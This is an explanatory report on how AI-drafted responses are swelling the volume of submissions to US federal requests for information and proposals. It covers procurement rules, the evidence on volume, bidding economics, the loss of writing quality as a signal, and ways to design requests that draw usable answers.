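# AI-generated responses to US federal requests for information and proposals

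## The October 2026 report and how agencies ask companies for information and bids

For larger purchases from private companies, US federal agencies usually begin by asking questions in writing. A request for information (RFI) asks companies what they can supply. It comes before any competition, and answering it doesn't win a company a contract. A request for proposals (RFP) invites bids, which the agency evaluates and may turn into a contract. Companies answer both in writing, and a chatbot can now draft a response in minutes. At least one senior official thinks agencies are getting far more responses than they can comfortably read.

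Anil Chaudhry, senior advisor for AI, autonomy and national security at the Department of Transportation, spoke at the SAP Public Sector Summit in Washington on 14 October 2026. "We used to get maybe 10 responses to an RFI or RFP," he told the audience. He said the number was now 500 because "everybody puts it in a chatbot and sends it to us." Wilkinson (2026) reported the remarks the next day in *AI slop responses to RFPs, RFIs are overwhelming federal agencies*, an article for FedScoop, a trade outlet that covers federal technology. The article does not tie the figure to a particular notice, and a fiftyfold increase may not be typical.

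Chaudhry also called the volume a whole-of-government problem and added that "we have whole-of-government teams working on these problems." FedScoop's summary, printed under the headline, condenses this to a single effort "taking shape" to combat AI-generated responses to market research inquiries. But Chaudhry described teams already at work, and "these problems" refers back to officials "getting overwhelmed by qualitative information", which could include public comments or grant applications as easily as answers to an RFI.

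The only public evidence so far of a joint effort against machine-written answers is one sentence from Chaudhry. Nobody has named the effort. Wilkinson's article gives no lead agency, mandate or budget, and no later announcement has come to light, though teams that work through internal memos might leave little public trace. Two other developments from the same month are separate but easy to confuse with it. On 1 October the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, issued a policy on how agencies buy AI, which they can use immediately, as Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. On 27 October Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) covered experts' concerns about the government's own use of AI, noting that no federal acquisition rule governs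 how agencies use it to evaluate bids.

The word "slop" appears in FedScoop's headline but in none of the Chaudhry quotations Wilkinson printed. An AI-assisted response is one that a company drafted partly or wholly with generative AI, whatever its quality. AI slop is fluent AI-generated text that has little substance and that the sender hardly checked. If a company with twenty years of relevant work uses a chatbot to tidy its account of that work, the response is AI-assisted and still useful. Slop may look just the same to the reader. In an RFI that Wilkinson quotes, Immigration and Customs Enforcement observed that generative AI makes it easier to produce "highly polished, technically accurate written proposals" and asked vendors how to tell proven ability from generated prose. Accuracy alone doesn't prove ability, because a company can send a correct description of work it has never done.

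Chaudhry does not seem to object to AI assistance itself. In an interview summarized in GovCIO Media's *DOT Advisor*, he discussed how AI lets contractors respond to more solicitations, argued against a governmentwide cap on AI use in procurement, and asked instead for disclosure. His complaint in October was about volume. Five hundred responses would overwhelm an office that had planned for ten, even if all of them were careful and honest.

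### The purchasing sequence

The government is partway through rewriting the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. The codified FAR is still on the books, but from 2025 on, the FAR Council (the interagency body that maintains the regulation) posted rewritten text alongside it as "model deviations". Agencies had 30 days to adopt each one through a deviation of their own, according to the National Law Review. Virtually all of them did, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026). The White House budget office, OMB (2026), describes those deviations as temporary and the rulemaking that began in June 2026 as the way to embed the changes in the FAR itself. By 25 September the council had started eight of the twelve planned rulemakings, with no date for final rules, according to Wiley Rein's *FAR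 Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules* (2026).

Most agencies work from the model deviation, and the rules described below come from it unless marked otherwise. Section numbers may change because the June proposals would move market research from Part 10 to a new Subpart 7.2, which would also encourage agencies to use RFIs and draft RFPs.

Suppose a federal highway office wants software that examines drone photographs of bridges and flags cracks for an engineer to inspect. It expects to spend $4 million over five years. That is well above the simplified acquisition threshold, the dollar limit below which simpler procedures apply.

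The office starts with market research, which means learning what exists, who sells it and on what terms. Under Part 10 of the *FAR Overhaul*, it must do this before it writes new requirements or solicits offers of this size. It must first ask whether an existing governmentwide contract offers a suitable commercial product, then whether it could change its requirements to use such a contract, and then whether another source sells a commercial product or somebody could modify one. It must answer these questions before it concludes that only a "nondevelopmental item" will do, which roughly means something that already exists but that companies do not sell to the general public.

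The office can largely choose how to find this out. In Washington Technology's *Rewrite of market research rules aims to give agencies more flexibility* (2025), a GSA official named Koses explained that the FAR no longer lists techniques that agencies must use, and suggested an expert panel or a "reverse industry day", at which companies brief the buyers. Our highway office instead issues an RFI, asking which products detect cracks, how fine a crack they can detect, which kinds of bridge they work on, and roughly what they cost.

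It might publish a sources-sought notice instead, or as well. This notice is similar to an RFI and asks interested companies to describe their capabilities. Agencies often use one to judge whether enough capable small businesses exist to justify a set-aside, a competition reserved for small businesses or another defined group. Officials use the two names loosely, and neither notice leads directly to an award.

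After receiving the answers, the office drafts its RFP. The rules encourage it to publish the draft for comment and hold a conference with industry. The final RFP is a solicitation, a formal invitation to bid. It specifies what each proposal must contain, when it is due, and the factors the office will use to judge it. A company that submits a proposal is called an offeror. The contracting officer, the official with legal authority to award and manage the contract, handles offerors' questions and must amend the RFP if the office changes its requirements.

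After the deadline, an evaluation team assesses the proposals against the factors. A source selection authority, by default the contracting officer, chooses the proposal that offers the best value. The office may make the award without negotiating, if it announced this in the RFP, or first negotiate with the strongest offerors and let them revise their proposals. Within three days of the award, it must notify the remaining losing offerors, telling them how many proposals it received and giving a general reason why theirs were not chosen. Companies that answered the RFI get no such count and may never learn how many others responded. A losing offeror can ask for a debriefing and can file a bid protest, a formal challenge usually heard by the Government Accountability Office or the Court of Federal Claims.

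### What an agency must do with an answer

Under Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul*, an answer to the highway office's RFI and a proposal answering its RFP have very different standing.

| | Response to an RFI | Proposal answering a competitive RFP |
|---|---|---|
| Legal effect | Not an offer; the agency cannot accept it to form a contract | An offer that can become a contract |
| What the notice must contain | A statement that the agency intends no award from the RFI, will not pay for the information and will treat responses as information only | The requirement, the expected terms, the contents of a proposal, and the evaluation factors with their relative importance |
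| How the agency must judge it | No set method | Solely on the factors and subfactors in the RFP |
| If it comes late | No set rule | The agency will not consider it, with narrow exceptions |
| What the agency owes the sender | Protection against unauthorized disclosure | The same protection, written notice of exclusion or loss, and a debriefing on timely request |

The RFI column lists few duties. The highway office may skim its 500 answers, read 30 closely and put the rest aside. The RFI provisions do not oblige it to score the answers, reply to them or explain its choices. Its duties are more about how it conducts the research. It may ask companies only for the minimum information it needs, and it must document the results in a way that suits the size and complexity of the purchase. If it tells one company something that others would need to prepare a proposal, it must make that information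 public as soon as practicable.

Agencies lose this freedom in one early exchange, which an agency facing a flood of responses could start by accident. In what Part 15 calls the advisory multistep process, the office publishes a general description of the purchase and invites companies to send information, so that it can advise them whether they look like viable competitors. It must then evaluate every response against the criteria in the notice and advise every respondent in writing. It must give those it considers unlikely to succeed the general basis for that opinion, and tell all respondents that they may compete regardless. If 500 companies responded, the office would have to send 500 letters, and all 500 companies could still bid.

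Once proposals arrive, the older, codified *15.305 Proposal evaluation*, like the new text, requires agencies to assess them solely on the factors in the solicitation. It also requires agencies to document strengths, deficiencies, significant weaknesses and risks in the contract file. An evaluator who is fairly sure that a chatbot wrote a proposal cannot mark it down for that alone if the RFP did not address AI use. The evaluator can lower the rating only for faults in what the proposal offers, judged by the factors in the RFP.

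### Why a flood does different harm at each stage

The main danger at the RFI stage is a distorted picture of the market. The highway office might get one answer from a company that has photographed bridges for a decade and another from a two-person reseller that pasted the notice into a chatbot. Both may send six polished pages on crack detection. If most of the 500 answers come from companies like the reseller, the office could conclude that far more companies can do the work than actually can.

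Several decisions depend on that belief. The older Part 10, which Crowell & Moring's *FAR Part 10 crosswalk* reproduces, had agencies find out whether small businesses would likely submit a competitive offer at fair market prices. The rewritten Part 10 drops this item, but anyone planning a set-aside still needs to know. If sixty small companies claim in confident prose that they can do the work, the office might reserve the competition for small businesses and then receive no bid it can safely accept. Similarly, if enough answers describe an off-the-shelf tool, the office may write its requirements around a commercial product that nobody sells. A chatbot given only the RFI will also tend to repeat the office's own assumptions, so a mistaken idea about, say, how well drones photograph the underside of a bridge ends up looking like industry consensus.

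Staff may also make the opposite mistake. If they stop believing any of the answers, they may fall back on companies they already know and leave unread a response from a newcomer with the right product. None of this necessarily breaks a rule, and a file recording 500 responses may even look unusually thorough. But these are inferences from how the process works. The difficulty Wilkinson reports is the work of sifting through responses, and the article gives no example of a purchase that went wrong because of it.

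In the RFP stage, the labor of evaluating proposals is the problem because the office cannot legally cut it short. If three evaluators each spend four hours on a proposal, ten proposals take 120 hours and 500 take 6,000, or nearly three years of full-time work for one person. Comparing the results and writing up the decision take more time.

The rules offer some relief, but most of it comes late. If the office plans to negotiate, it must first evaluate the proposals and then set a competitive range, the group best suited for further negotiation. It may limit that group to the greatest number that permits an efficient competition. The office must promptly tell each excluded offeror in writing why it was left out. The offeror then has three days to request a debriefing, which must cover how the office evaluated the significant elements of its proposal. The office may also reject every proposal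 if that is in the government's best interest, but it then loses months of work.

For some purchases, agencies can use a simpler method called "lowest price technically acceptable", in which evaluators check only whether each proposal meets the minimum requirements, and the cheapest acceptable one wins. Civilian agencies must avoid this method as far as practicable when they are mainly buying information technology services, and the bridge software may well fall into that category.

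It is hard to know how often an agency faces anything like the 6,000-hour case. Chaudhry gave one figure for RFIs and RFPs together, while FedScoop's summary mentions only market research. The flood is probably worse for RFIs, because a company that submits a proposal has to name a price and may have to do the work at that price, while a company that answers an RFI takes on no such obligation.

Trouble at the RFI stage can still add work later. Evaluation factors must let an agency meaningfully distinguish between competing proposals, and the highway office will struggle to write such factors if it learned little from its research about what separates good crack-detection software from bad. It might ask for "a sound technical approach", which a chatbot can easily supply.

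## How much responses have increased, and why

Nobody appears to have published a count of responses to federal notices before and after chatbots became common. Chaudhry's figures of ten and 500 are round numbers given at a conference. The other federal figure in circulation, a 40% rise, comes from a survey of unknown origin.

The Commerce Department's *Framework for AI Reporting (FAIR)* cites a 2024 survey in which "some agencies found a 40% increase in proposals" driven by AI tools, with nearly 90% of them non-compliant, meaning that they broke the solicitation's instructions. The short guide, written by the department's acquisition LAB, an in-house team that advises contracting offices, does not name the organization that ran the survey, the agencies that answered it or the number of proposals behind the percentages. It links to a page about AI in proposals at ProposalHelper, a proposal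 consultancy. The respondents may have counted their proposals or guessed. The LAB adds that it has seen similar evidence in many projects it advised on, which lends the claim some support, but it gives no numbers from them.

The 90% could also refer to either the extra proposals or all proposals. Suppose an office used to receive 100 proposals and now receives 140. If 90% of the extra 40 are non-compliant, the office has 36 more proposals it may be able to reject quickly and four more it must evaluate properly. If 90% of all 140 are non-compliant, only 14 are usable, and the office is probably worse off than before the rise.

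An office that once received ten responses would receive 14 after a 40% rise, but 500 by Chaudhry's figure. Both figures could be right about different notices, since they are about two years apart and drafting tools improved greatly in between. But handling 500 responses is a very different problem from handling 14, and evidence of the smaller rise doesn't justify planning for the larger one.

### Better counts from grants and freelance work

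Research funders keep better records. According to the Research on Research Institute's *Could agentic AI topple grant-funding systems?*, applications to 12 funders in six countries rose 17% from 2022 to 2024 and 57% from 2022 to 2025, which implies growth of about a third in 2025. The increases ranged from 14% for the British Academy's postdoctoral fellowships to 142% for the European Union's Marie Skłodowska-Curie fellowships.

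The 57% figure comes from a comment piece in *Nature* by Geraint Rees and James Wilsdon, though readers who work in contracting may know it as Elsevier's. *AI-Assisted Applications Strain Research Funders, Funding Forward Post Finds* (Smith, 2026) cites an Elsevier newsletter for the figure and describes the newsletter's source as a multinational European study, but the funders covered in the *Nature* piece included bodies in Australia, Canada and China.

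Rees and Wilsdon think AI played a significant part, but they wrote that it is "not yet possible to pinpoint exactly" how AI use affected volume or quality, according to Times Higher Education's *Research funders ‘flooded with AI-assisted applications’* (2026). Some of the growth clearly has other causes. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reported that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, rose more than 80% over a seven-year period that began well before ChatGPT, while the number of grants halved.

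The cleanest comparison comes from Freelancer.com, a site where employers post jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) used the site's internal database to study small coding jobs. The average job in the sample drew 28.9 applications before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 and 62.7 afterward, while the median rose from 19 to 46. Employers posted these jobs at nearly the same monthly rate in both periods, so a shortage of work explains little of the doubling. Most of the increase came from a 46% rise in the number of different workers applying, while applications per worker rose 23%.

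A doubling of responses to federal notices would therefore be unsurprising, and the increase may well be larger given growth since 2024. A typical fiftyfold rise would far exceed any measured increase, though a single widely shared RFI could still draw 500 responses.

### How an agency could measure the rise

The highway office from the previous section could answer the question for itself with a few weeks of work in its own files. It would match notices from 2021 and 2022 with recent ones and compare four things.

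| Measure | How to count it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per comparable notice | Median across matched notices, with RFIs and RFPs apart | Gives the size of the rise |
| Share compliant | Proposals that follow every instruction, or RFI answers that address every question | Separates responses that staff can set aside quickly from those they must study |
| Share from new firms | Senders with no earlier response to the office and no federal award | Distinguishes new entrants from known firms that respond more often |
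| Hours spent | A log kept by readers, with first reading and full evaluation apart | Measures the burden itself |

The hardest part is finding comparable notices, since a notice for bridge software and one for road salt attract different respondents. The office should match notices by product, expected value, page limit, days open, whether the competition was reserved for small businesses and, for reasons explained below, the length of the first submission. The median is safer than the average because one notice that spreads on social media could double the average.

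For RFPs, the contract file should already show how many proposals the office received, because the letters to losing offerors include that number. For RFIs, an office that deleted the emailed responses has no baseline for measuring an increase. The hours spent reviewing responses are probably lost too, unless someone kept a log. An office without these records can at least start keeping them now.

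The Defense Department's two research programs for small businesses received 71,146 applications in fiscal years 2019 to 2023, or about 14,200 a year, according to the National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026). Nearly all of them came before chatbots were in wide use. The review could not identify long-term trends from so few years, but it recommended the data as a baseline for later research. Comparable totals for 2024 to 2026 would give the first solid federal measure of the rise, though for research awards rather than ordinary purchases.

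### Why a firm with little chance now responds

A firm has reason to respond when its chance of winning multiplied by the profit from the contract exceeds the cost of responding. For example, a firm with a 1% chance of winning a contract that would earn it $200,000 has an expected gain of $2,000. It would not respond if preparing a proposal cost $8,000, but if a chatbot cut that cost to $200, responding would be worth $1,800 on average.

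The $8,000 figure is realistic. AutogenAI, which sells proposal software, reports from its own research that the average RFP response takes 87.4 hours, which costs about $7,900 at $90 an hour. Writing takes only 35% of those hours, while understanding the documents takes 30% and checking compliance takes 35%. Teams that use AI report spending 30% less time on proposals, a much smaller saving than the 97.5% in the example. AutogenAI benefits from making the saving look large, so a figure this modest is probably fair for careful teams using the tools of that time.

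The $200 cost is for a firm that skips most of the reading and checking. It covers a little over two hours of work at $90 an hour.

| How the firm responds | Cost | Average result at a 1% chance | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful team without AI | $8,000 | Loses $6,000 | 4% |
| Careful team with AI, 30% cheaper | $5,600 | Loses $3,600 | 2.8% |
| Quick chatbot draft, hardly checked | $200 | Gains $1,800 | 0.1% |

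So cheap drafting helps the least careful firms most. A careful firm still won't bid on a contract it has a 1% chance of winning, while a careless one can profitably bid with a 0.1% chance. This would also explain why so many of the additional proposals in the LAB's survey ignored the instructions.

As more firms enter, each one's chance of winning falls, which eventually stops the growth. If every firm had an equal chance at the $200,000, entering would stop being profitable at 25 firms if a response cost $8,000, and at 1,000 firms if it cost $200. Real firms do not have equal chances, and the calculation assumes that a hasty proposal can win. Still, it shows that cheap drafting could lead to a very large rise in responses, at least arithmetically.

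Answering an RFI doesn't directly win a contract, so the expected gain is smaller. According to slides from Unanet, another software vendor, a response takes three to five hours, apparently by hand. At $90 an hour, four hours costs $360. Suppose a response raises the firm's chance of a later $200,000 profit by a tenth of a percentage point, perhaps because an official remembers the firm's name. The response is then worth $200, which is too little to justify writing it by hand. Drafting it with a chatbot in ten minutes costs $15 at the same hourly rate, so the firm will now respond.

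Reputation might restrain some of these firms. In *Navigating the AI Era of Competitive US GovCon*, a Winning the Business article for proposal writers, two former GSA contracting officers said that buyers forgive an unknown company's first poor proposal but form a bad impression after a second. This may deter a company that wants to work with one office for years. A reseller that sends the same draft to forty agencies has less to lose, particularly if staff there are too busy to remember it.

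Senders don't bear the burden of reading their responses. If agency staff spend 45 minutes on each RFI response, ten responses take 7.5 hours, about one working day. Five hundred take 375 hours, more than nine weeks for one person. The LAB's 40% rise would bring ten responses to 14, which would take 10.5 hours to read. Staff might complain about that increase, but the office would hardly need a whole-of-government team to handle it.

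### The drafting tools

Wilkinson cites InspectMind, Nomic and Datagrid as evidence that vendors now cater to companies in a hurry. These may be the wrong examples, because all three companies are better known for serving construction and design firms than federal bidders. Federal agencies use RFIs for market research, but in construction an RFI is a question that a builder sends to the architect or engineer when a drawing is unclear, such as which of two beam sizes is correct. The three companies' tools probably draft answers to these building questions. The article does not distinguish between the two kinds of RFI.

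Other products do serve federal bidders. Deltek markets software that turns an RFP into an outline and cross-checks pricing and compliance, and promises that a team can win more work without hiring. AutogenAI's *Why AI is the competitive edge in federal and defense RFPs* is a sales pitch to the same customers. Such tools increasingly handle reading and checking as well as writing, so the careful team's $5,600 cost should fall further. The share of non-compliant proposals should fall too, even if the total keeps rising.

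General chatbots probably matter more than any of these products, because a firm can use one without a specialist subscription.

### Other causes of the rise

The LAB attributes the increase partly to agencies' greater use of phased competitions, which often ask for only a short written response at first. Many companies then send something quick just to be included. This would raise the number of weak submissions even without chatbots. If a five-page first submission costs $1,000 to prepare without AI, the firm in the earlier example needs only a 0.5% chance of winning to break even, compared with 4% for a full proposal.

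Chatbots also save the most effort on short submissions, so the effects of AI and shorter submissions reinforce each other and are hard to separate. An agency could try to separate them by looking only at notices that still require a full-length proposal at the outset. If responses to those have risen sharply, easier drafting or searching is the likelier cause. If they have barely increased, the agency's own short first phases may be a better explanation than AI.

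Automated alerts make it easier for firms to find notices, which used to take hours of looking through listings. USFCR's *Federal Contracting in the Age of AI*, written for contractors by a company that sells them services, describes platforms that match firms with suitable opportunities in minutes. Alerts would bring in firms that don't usually respond to an office's notices, and a firm that combines an alert with a drafting tool could respond with almost no human attention. But nobody has measured how many responses begin this way, and commercial alert services existed long before ChatGPT.

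A shortage of contracts could also push more firms toward each remaining notice. The government is closing some of the large shared contracts that many agencies use to buy from approved companies. The National Institutes of Health cancelled a planned one for information technology, CIO-SP4. Ricky Clark, who directs the center responsible, said in Federal News Network's *CIO-SP4 post-mortem* (2026) that a review had found heavy duplication of services and contractors. Smith (2026) reported in *HHS to Sunset All NITAAC GWACs in October* that the center's existing contracts were to end on 29 October, with the work moving to GSA. That date was two weeks after Chaudhry spoke, so the closure can explain little of what he described.

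Consolidation is the least supported of the proposed causes. It could even reduce responses, because companies that don't hold one of the surviving shared contracts cannot bid on orders placed through them. Judging its effect would require a count of open notices by year and type, and no such count has been found.

Staff cuts make any volume of responses harder for agencies to read, though they do not increase the volume. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that the workforce at 22 large agencies fell by nearly 256,000 people, or more than 11%, between December 2024 and January 2026. Losses ranged from about 1% at Homeland Security to over 45% at Education. These figures cover all employees, so losses among contracting staff may have been smaller or larger.

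Veterans Affairs signed more than $78 billion in contracts in fiscal year 2025, and its acquisition centers lost an average of 15% of their contracting officials, according to a GAO review reported by U.S. Medicine. The procurement scholars Tillipman and Schooner describe a "self-inflicted capacity crisis" that left some agencies unable to perform basic purchasing tasks. GSA has started hiring again, and its purchasing arm wants 1,000 new employees, many of them at entry level (Robles, 2026, *GSA procurement shop aims to hire 1,000 employees with an entry-level emphasis*). New recruits will need time to learn to recognize when a well-written response is technically unsound.

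How much the staff cuts matter depends on which volume figure is right. With 15% fewer readers, each remaining reader has about 18% more to do, even if the number of responses stays the same. If responses also rose by 40%, the load per person is about 65% heavier, and the cuts account for a good part of the increase. If responses rose fiftyfold, the cuts account for very little of it. An official who has lost a sixth of the team may not be able to tell the two effects apart, which is another reason to log hours and responses separately.

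Of these causes, the evidence is strongest for short first phases and easier drafting. The LAB has direct experience with short first phases. The freelance data is a close parallel for easier drafting, because applications doubled without any comparable change in how employers posted jobs.

### Why polished text stops separating strong firms from weak ones

A good written response used to be evidence that the firm knew the subject. Suppose a highway office asks how a product copes with glare on wet steel. An engineer who has solved the problem can write a specific page on it in an hour. Someone at a reseller would need days of research to write anything as specific, and would usually send boilerplate instead. Because weak firms rarely did that research, the office could learn from a specific page even if it could not check every statement. Economists call this a costly signal, after work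 by Michael Spence in 1973. Either firm can now use a chatbot to produce such a page in a minute.

Galdin and Silbert tested whether this happens in practice. Their sample covered about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, posted between January 2021 and July 2024, and 2.7 million applications from 212,000 workers. They had a language model score each application on nine questions. Five were about how well the application fitted the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the goal. The other four were about general matters such as relevant experience and clear English. If a worker had pasted nearly the same text elsewhere, the researchers set the scores for fit to zero. They measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job and the application.

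Before ChatGPT, employers were willing to pay more for workers who tailored their applications. Scoring one standard deviation higher on tailoring improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as lowering the bid by $26, on jobs where the average bid was about $149. Employers valued tailoring because it took more effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to finish the job.

Afterward, employers were willing to pay much less for tailoring, and a tailored application no longer predicted whether the worker would complete the job. Among applications written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones had taken less effort.

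The researchers then built a model of the earlier market and simulated what would happen if written applications carried no information. In the simulation, employers hired workers from the most able fifth 19% less often and those from the least able fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell 5%. These figures are simulated effects of a complete loss of information, not observed changes in hiring.

Employers in the simulation ended up very slightly better off, because lower prices roughly made up for weaker workers. The strong workers bore most of the loss. This is little comfort to an agency when the stakes are higher than a bad $100 website. Software that misses cracks in a bridge, for example, could cost far more than the agency saved on the contract.

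Federal buyers can also consult records of past contracts and question a bidder's engineers, which the freelance employers could not do. However, the ratings and work histories on Freelancer.com were poor substitutes for the written application, since workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability. Federal performance records may be more informative than star ratings on small jobs, but an agency should check this before relying on those records.

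Evidence from grant applications is consistent with this. In the Rees and Wilsdon study, 5% of applications fell below funders' quality threshold in 2025, down from 20% in 2018. Better applications give reviewers fewer grounds for rejection. A separate analysis of 5,700 confidential proposals and 131,000 awards at two US science agencies linked the use of language models to more generic ideas that often repeated earlier projects, according to Times Higher Education's *Large language models reduce originality of research proposals* (2026).

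This seems to conflict with the LAB's survey, in which nearly 90% of proposals failed on compliance. But grant applicants are mostly trained researchers with an institution behind them, while anybody can send a federal office a short first-phase submission. The survey also dates from 2024, when chatbots were worse at following long instructions. Non-compliant proposals are easier to handle, since a reader can often spot a missing section in five minutes. If the tools fill in the missing sections but the firms are no more capable, agencies will have fewer proposals they can reject quickly and more that look acceptable. Federal News Network's September 2026 commentary, *When every proposal is good, what does the government evaluate next?*, treats this as already happening and a well-written proposal as the minimum that buyers expect.

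### The case for cheap drafting

A serious fault of the old system was that it rewarded firms for being good at proposals. A large contractor with a proposal department could spend $8,000 on each of twenty bids, lose nineteen and carry on. The total, $160,000, might be a year's profit for a five-person engineering company. The consultancy Deloitte says generative AI could help smaller and nontraditional vendors compete, but acknowledges that it would make large proposals easier for everyone to write.

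The entry calculation also supports this argument. A capable new company with a 3% chance at the $200,000 profit has an expected gain of $6,000, so it would not bid if a proposal cost $8,000. It would bid at $5,600, the cost for a careful team using AI. If an agency could restore the old cost of writing, it would lose this company along with the resellers.

The company might also have been at an unfair disadvantage when polished writing was taken as a sign of competence. Its engineers may know a great deal about bridges but write badly, or write well only in a language other than English. In such cases polish reflected a skill the agency did not need, and a chatbot that removes the difference in polish makes the competition fairer.

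Workers who had never won a job on the freelance site sent 12.5% of applications before ChatGPT and 20.7% afterward, but there is less evidence that they benefited. An application's chance of success fell by more than half over the same period, and Galdin and Silbert's summary figures do not show whether newcomers won a larger share of the jobs. AutogenAI reports that teams using AI increased their win rates by 22% on average, but bidders cannot all gain this much once they all use AI, because the number of contracts stays the same.

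A large volume of responses can also harm the small firms that cheap drafting allows to compete. The article in Winning the Business advises sellers that buyers prefer people they know, like and trust, and that competitors often secure a win well before the solicitation appears. A large volume strengthens that preference, so the newcomer that saved $2,400 on its proposal may find it harder to get it read closely. Agencies that want to benefit from wider access should therefore record how many new firms pass the first reading, as well as how many respond.

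## Writing a request for information that draws usable answers

An agency that wants fewer weak answers can start by improving the notice. Part 10 of the *FAR Overhaul* doesn't require an RFI, and it leaves the wording, format and audience of any notice almost entirely to the agency.

### Deciding whether to ask, and why

The highway office from the earlier sections should first check existing records. Someone must search the governmentwide contracts anyway. If that search finds three crack-detection products, the office can send its remaining questions to their sellers and skip the public notice. If it finds none, past contract data may show who has sold similar software to other agencies, and for how much.

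An agency that skips the RFI may miss capable companies. PilieroMazza, a law firm that advises contractors, warned that without clear benchmarks agencies may narrow their outreach and leave out small businesses. A search of federal awards won't find companies that have never won one. An RFI is therefore worth issuing when the office suspects that capable companies exist outside its records, and when finding them could change what it does next.

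Each question should inform a particular decision. Part 10 nearly requires this by limiting requests to the minimum information. Read literally, the limit allows only what the office needs to decide whether a commercial product will do, which would exclude questions about small-business capability. But the small-business rules rely on market research, so such questions are very probably safe.

The highway office must decide whether to order through an existing contract, how fine a crack to specify, whether to reserve the competition for small businesses, and how much to budget. Asking about a company's "vision for AI in infrastructure" doesn't help with any of these decisions, and a chatbot can write a polished answer to that question.

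### A question that depends on the company's records

Suppose the draft RFI includes the line "Describe your approach to detecting cracks in bridge photographs." A chatbot can use that line alone to write two good pages on image quality, training data, confidence scores and review by an engineer, but those pages would not help with any of the four decisions.

The office could ask this instead:

> Name one project since January 2023 in which your product, or a named subcontractor's, detected cracks in photographs of a bridge or similar structure. Give the contract or purchase order number, a customer contact the agency may call, the dates, the narrowest crack the product reliably found and who measured it, and a price range for one year's use. If you have no such project, write "none" and give the date when the agency could test a working product.

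A company with a real project can answer in half an hour, with or without a chatbot, while other companies would have to invent or borrow the details.

| Item | What a chatbot can supply without the company's records | How the office can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract or order number | An invented number, or a real one that belongs to another company | Look up federal awards and match the company and the work; ask the customer about other orders |
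| Customer contact | A name and job title, invented or taken from a website | Call through the customer's main switchboard |
| Dates | Plausible dates | Compare them with the award record and the customer's account |
| Measured result | A plausible figure, perhaps from a published paper | Ask the customer, or request the test report |
| Price range | A guess based on public prices | Compare it with past awards and prices on existing contracts |

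A chatbot with web access can find a real contract number in seconds, so the new question helps only if somebody checks the answers. The price and the measured result remain the least reliable items. A price range in an RFI response is not binding, and companies may have measured cracks under different conditions, one on clean concrete in a laboratory and another from photographs of a wet bridge. The office should treat both figures as rough until it has seen a test report or tested the product itself.

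The wording also has to let newcomers answer. A company that has sold only to a county or a private railroad has no federal contract number, so the question also accepts a purchase order. A start-up with a working product and no customers can write "none" and offer a test date. If the office discards every response that says "none", it will miss the kind of company an RFI is supposed to find.

### Format, access and follow-up

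A one-page form with a field for each item would suit these questions. The office might add a half-page box where companies can point out mistaken assumptions in the notice. Companies can use a chatbot to fill that box too, but staff can start with the boxes from companies whose projects staff have verified.

A page limit alone is less useful than it seems, because a chatbot can write to any length and a tight limit may attract more responses, as short first phases seem to.

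The main alternatives differ in whom they exclude, and an office can combine several.

| Method | What it saves | Whom it can shut out | What the FAR allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured form | Staff compare fields instead of reading essays | Companies whose product doesn't fit the fields | Allowed, if it asks only for the minimum information |
| Page limit | Reading time per answer | Companies with a product that is hard to explain briefly | Allowed; Part 10 sets no length |
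| Short calls | Long exchanges of written questions | Companies the office doesn't choose to call | Allowed, if no company gains an unfair advantage |
| Industry day | Repeated briefings and questions | Small or distant companies, unless they can join online | Allowed; Part 10 encourages exchanges with industry |
| Search of past contract data | Waiting for answers and reading them | Companies with no federal sales | Allowed; useful as a check on other methods |
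| Notice limited to holders of an existing contract | Caps the number of answers | Every company without that contract | Allowed; agencies must consider governmentwide contracts first |

Limiting the notice to contract holders is the surest way to cut volume, since an office that writes to 30 holders can get at most 30 answers. It also does the most to keep newcomers out. The highway office would probably do better with a form open to everybody, followed by a data search and a few calls. If the search finds several suitable products on an existing contract, limiting the notice to contract holders becomes the better choice.

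Two recent purchases show the mixture in practice. The Defense Logistics Agency received responses to an RFI from 15 firms, 14 of them small. According to GAO, the contracting officer followed up by email and phone over the next few months before deciding which of 38 line items to reserve for small businesses. That is feasible with 15 firms, but with 500 the office would need the form to narrow down which ones to call. GAO also reports that the Bureau of Prisons combined an RFI with searches of a small-business database and its own contractor records. Four small firms and one large one replied, and the agency concluded that it could not expect offers from two capable small businesses.

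The notice should also tell companies what will happen to their answers. The highway office could promise to check the projects they name and, by a stated date, call the companies whose projects are relevant. It should not promise every respondent an opinion on its chances, because that could commit the office to the advisory multistep process and its 500 letters. Staff should ask each company the same questions on the calls.

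Promising to check responses may discourage some weak ones. If the office discards a response as soon as a contract number fails to match, a reseller doesn't even gain name recognition by sending it. But the office has to follow through, because companies will learn quickly if it doesn't. Some agencies might also consider asking companies to disclose AI use or limiting how many responses each may send, though these rules raise their own enforcement problems.

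### How bad answers distort the budget

AI-generated answers can easily distort price estimates. Suppose 40 companies answer the highway office's price question, and the only one with a real product quotes $800,000 a year. The other 39 have asked chatbots for a typical figure, and most of their answers fall near $300,000. The median is about $300,000, so an office that relies on it will budget $1.5 million over five years for something that costs $4 million, and a realistic proposal will look overpriced.

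Here the median discards the only informed answer, although it usually protects an estimate from a few extreme ones. The office would do better to exclude every price from a company whose project it could not confirm, even if that leaves only one price to compare with past awards.

### Forty claims and the rule of two

Many doubtful claims can do the most harm when a contracting officer is deciding whether to set a contract aside for small businesses. Under the "rule of two" in Part 19 of the *FAR Overhaul*, the officer must set aside a contract above the micro-purchase threshold (the limit for the smallest purchases) if they reasonably expect at least two responsible small businesses to make offers that are competitive on market price, quality and delivery. A responsible business is one that is fit to perform the contract. An officer who doesn't set the contract aside must document why.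 There are some exceptions, including purchases from certain required sources.

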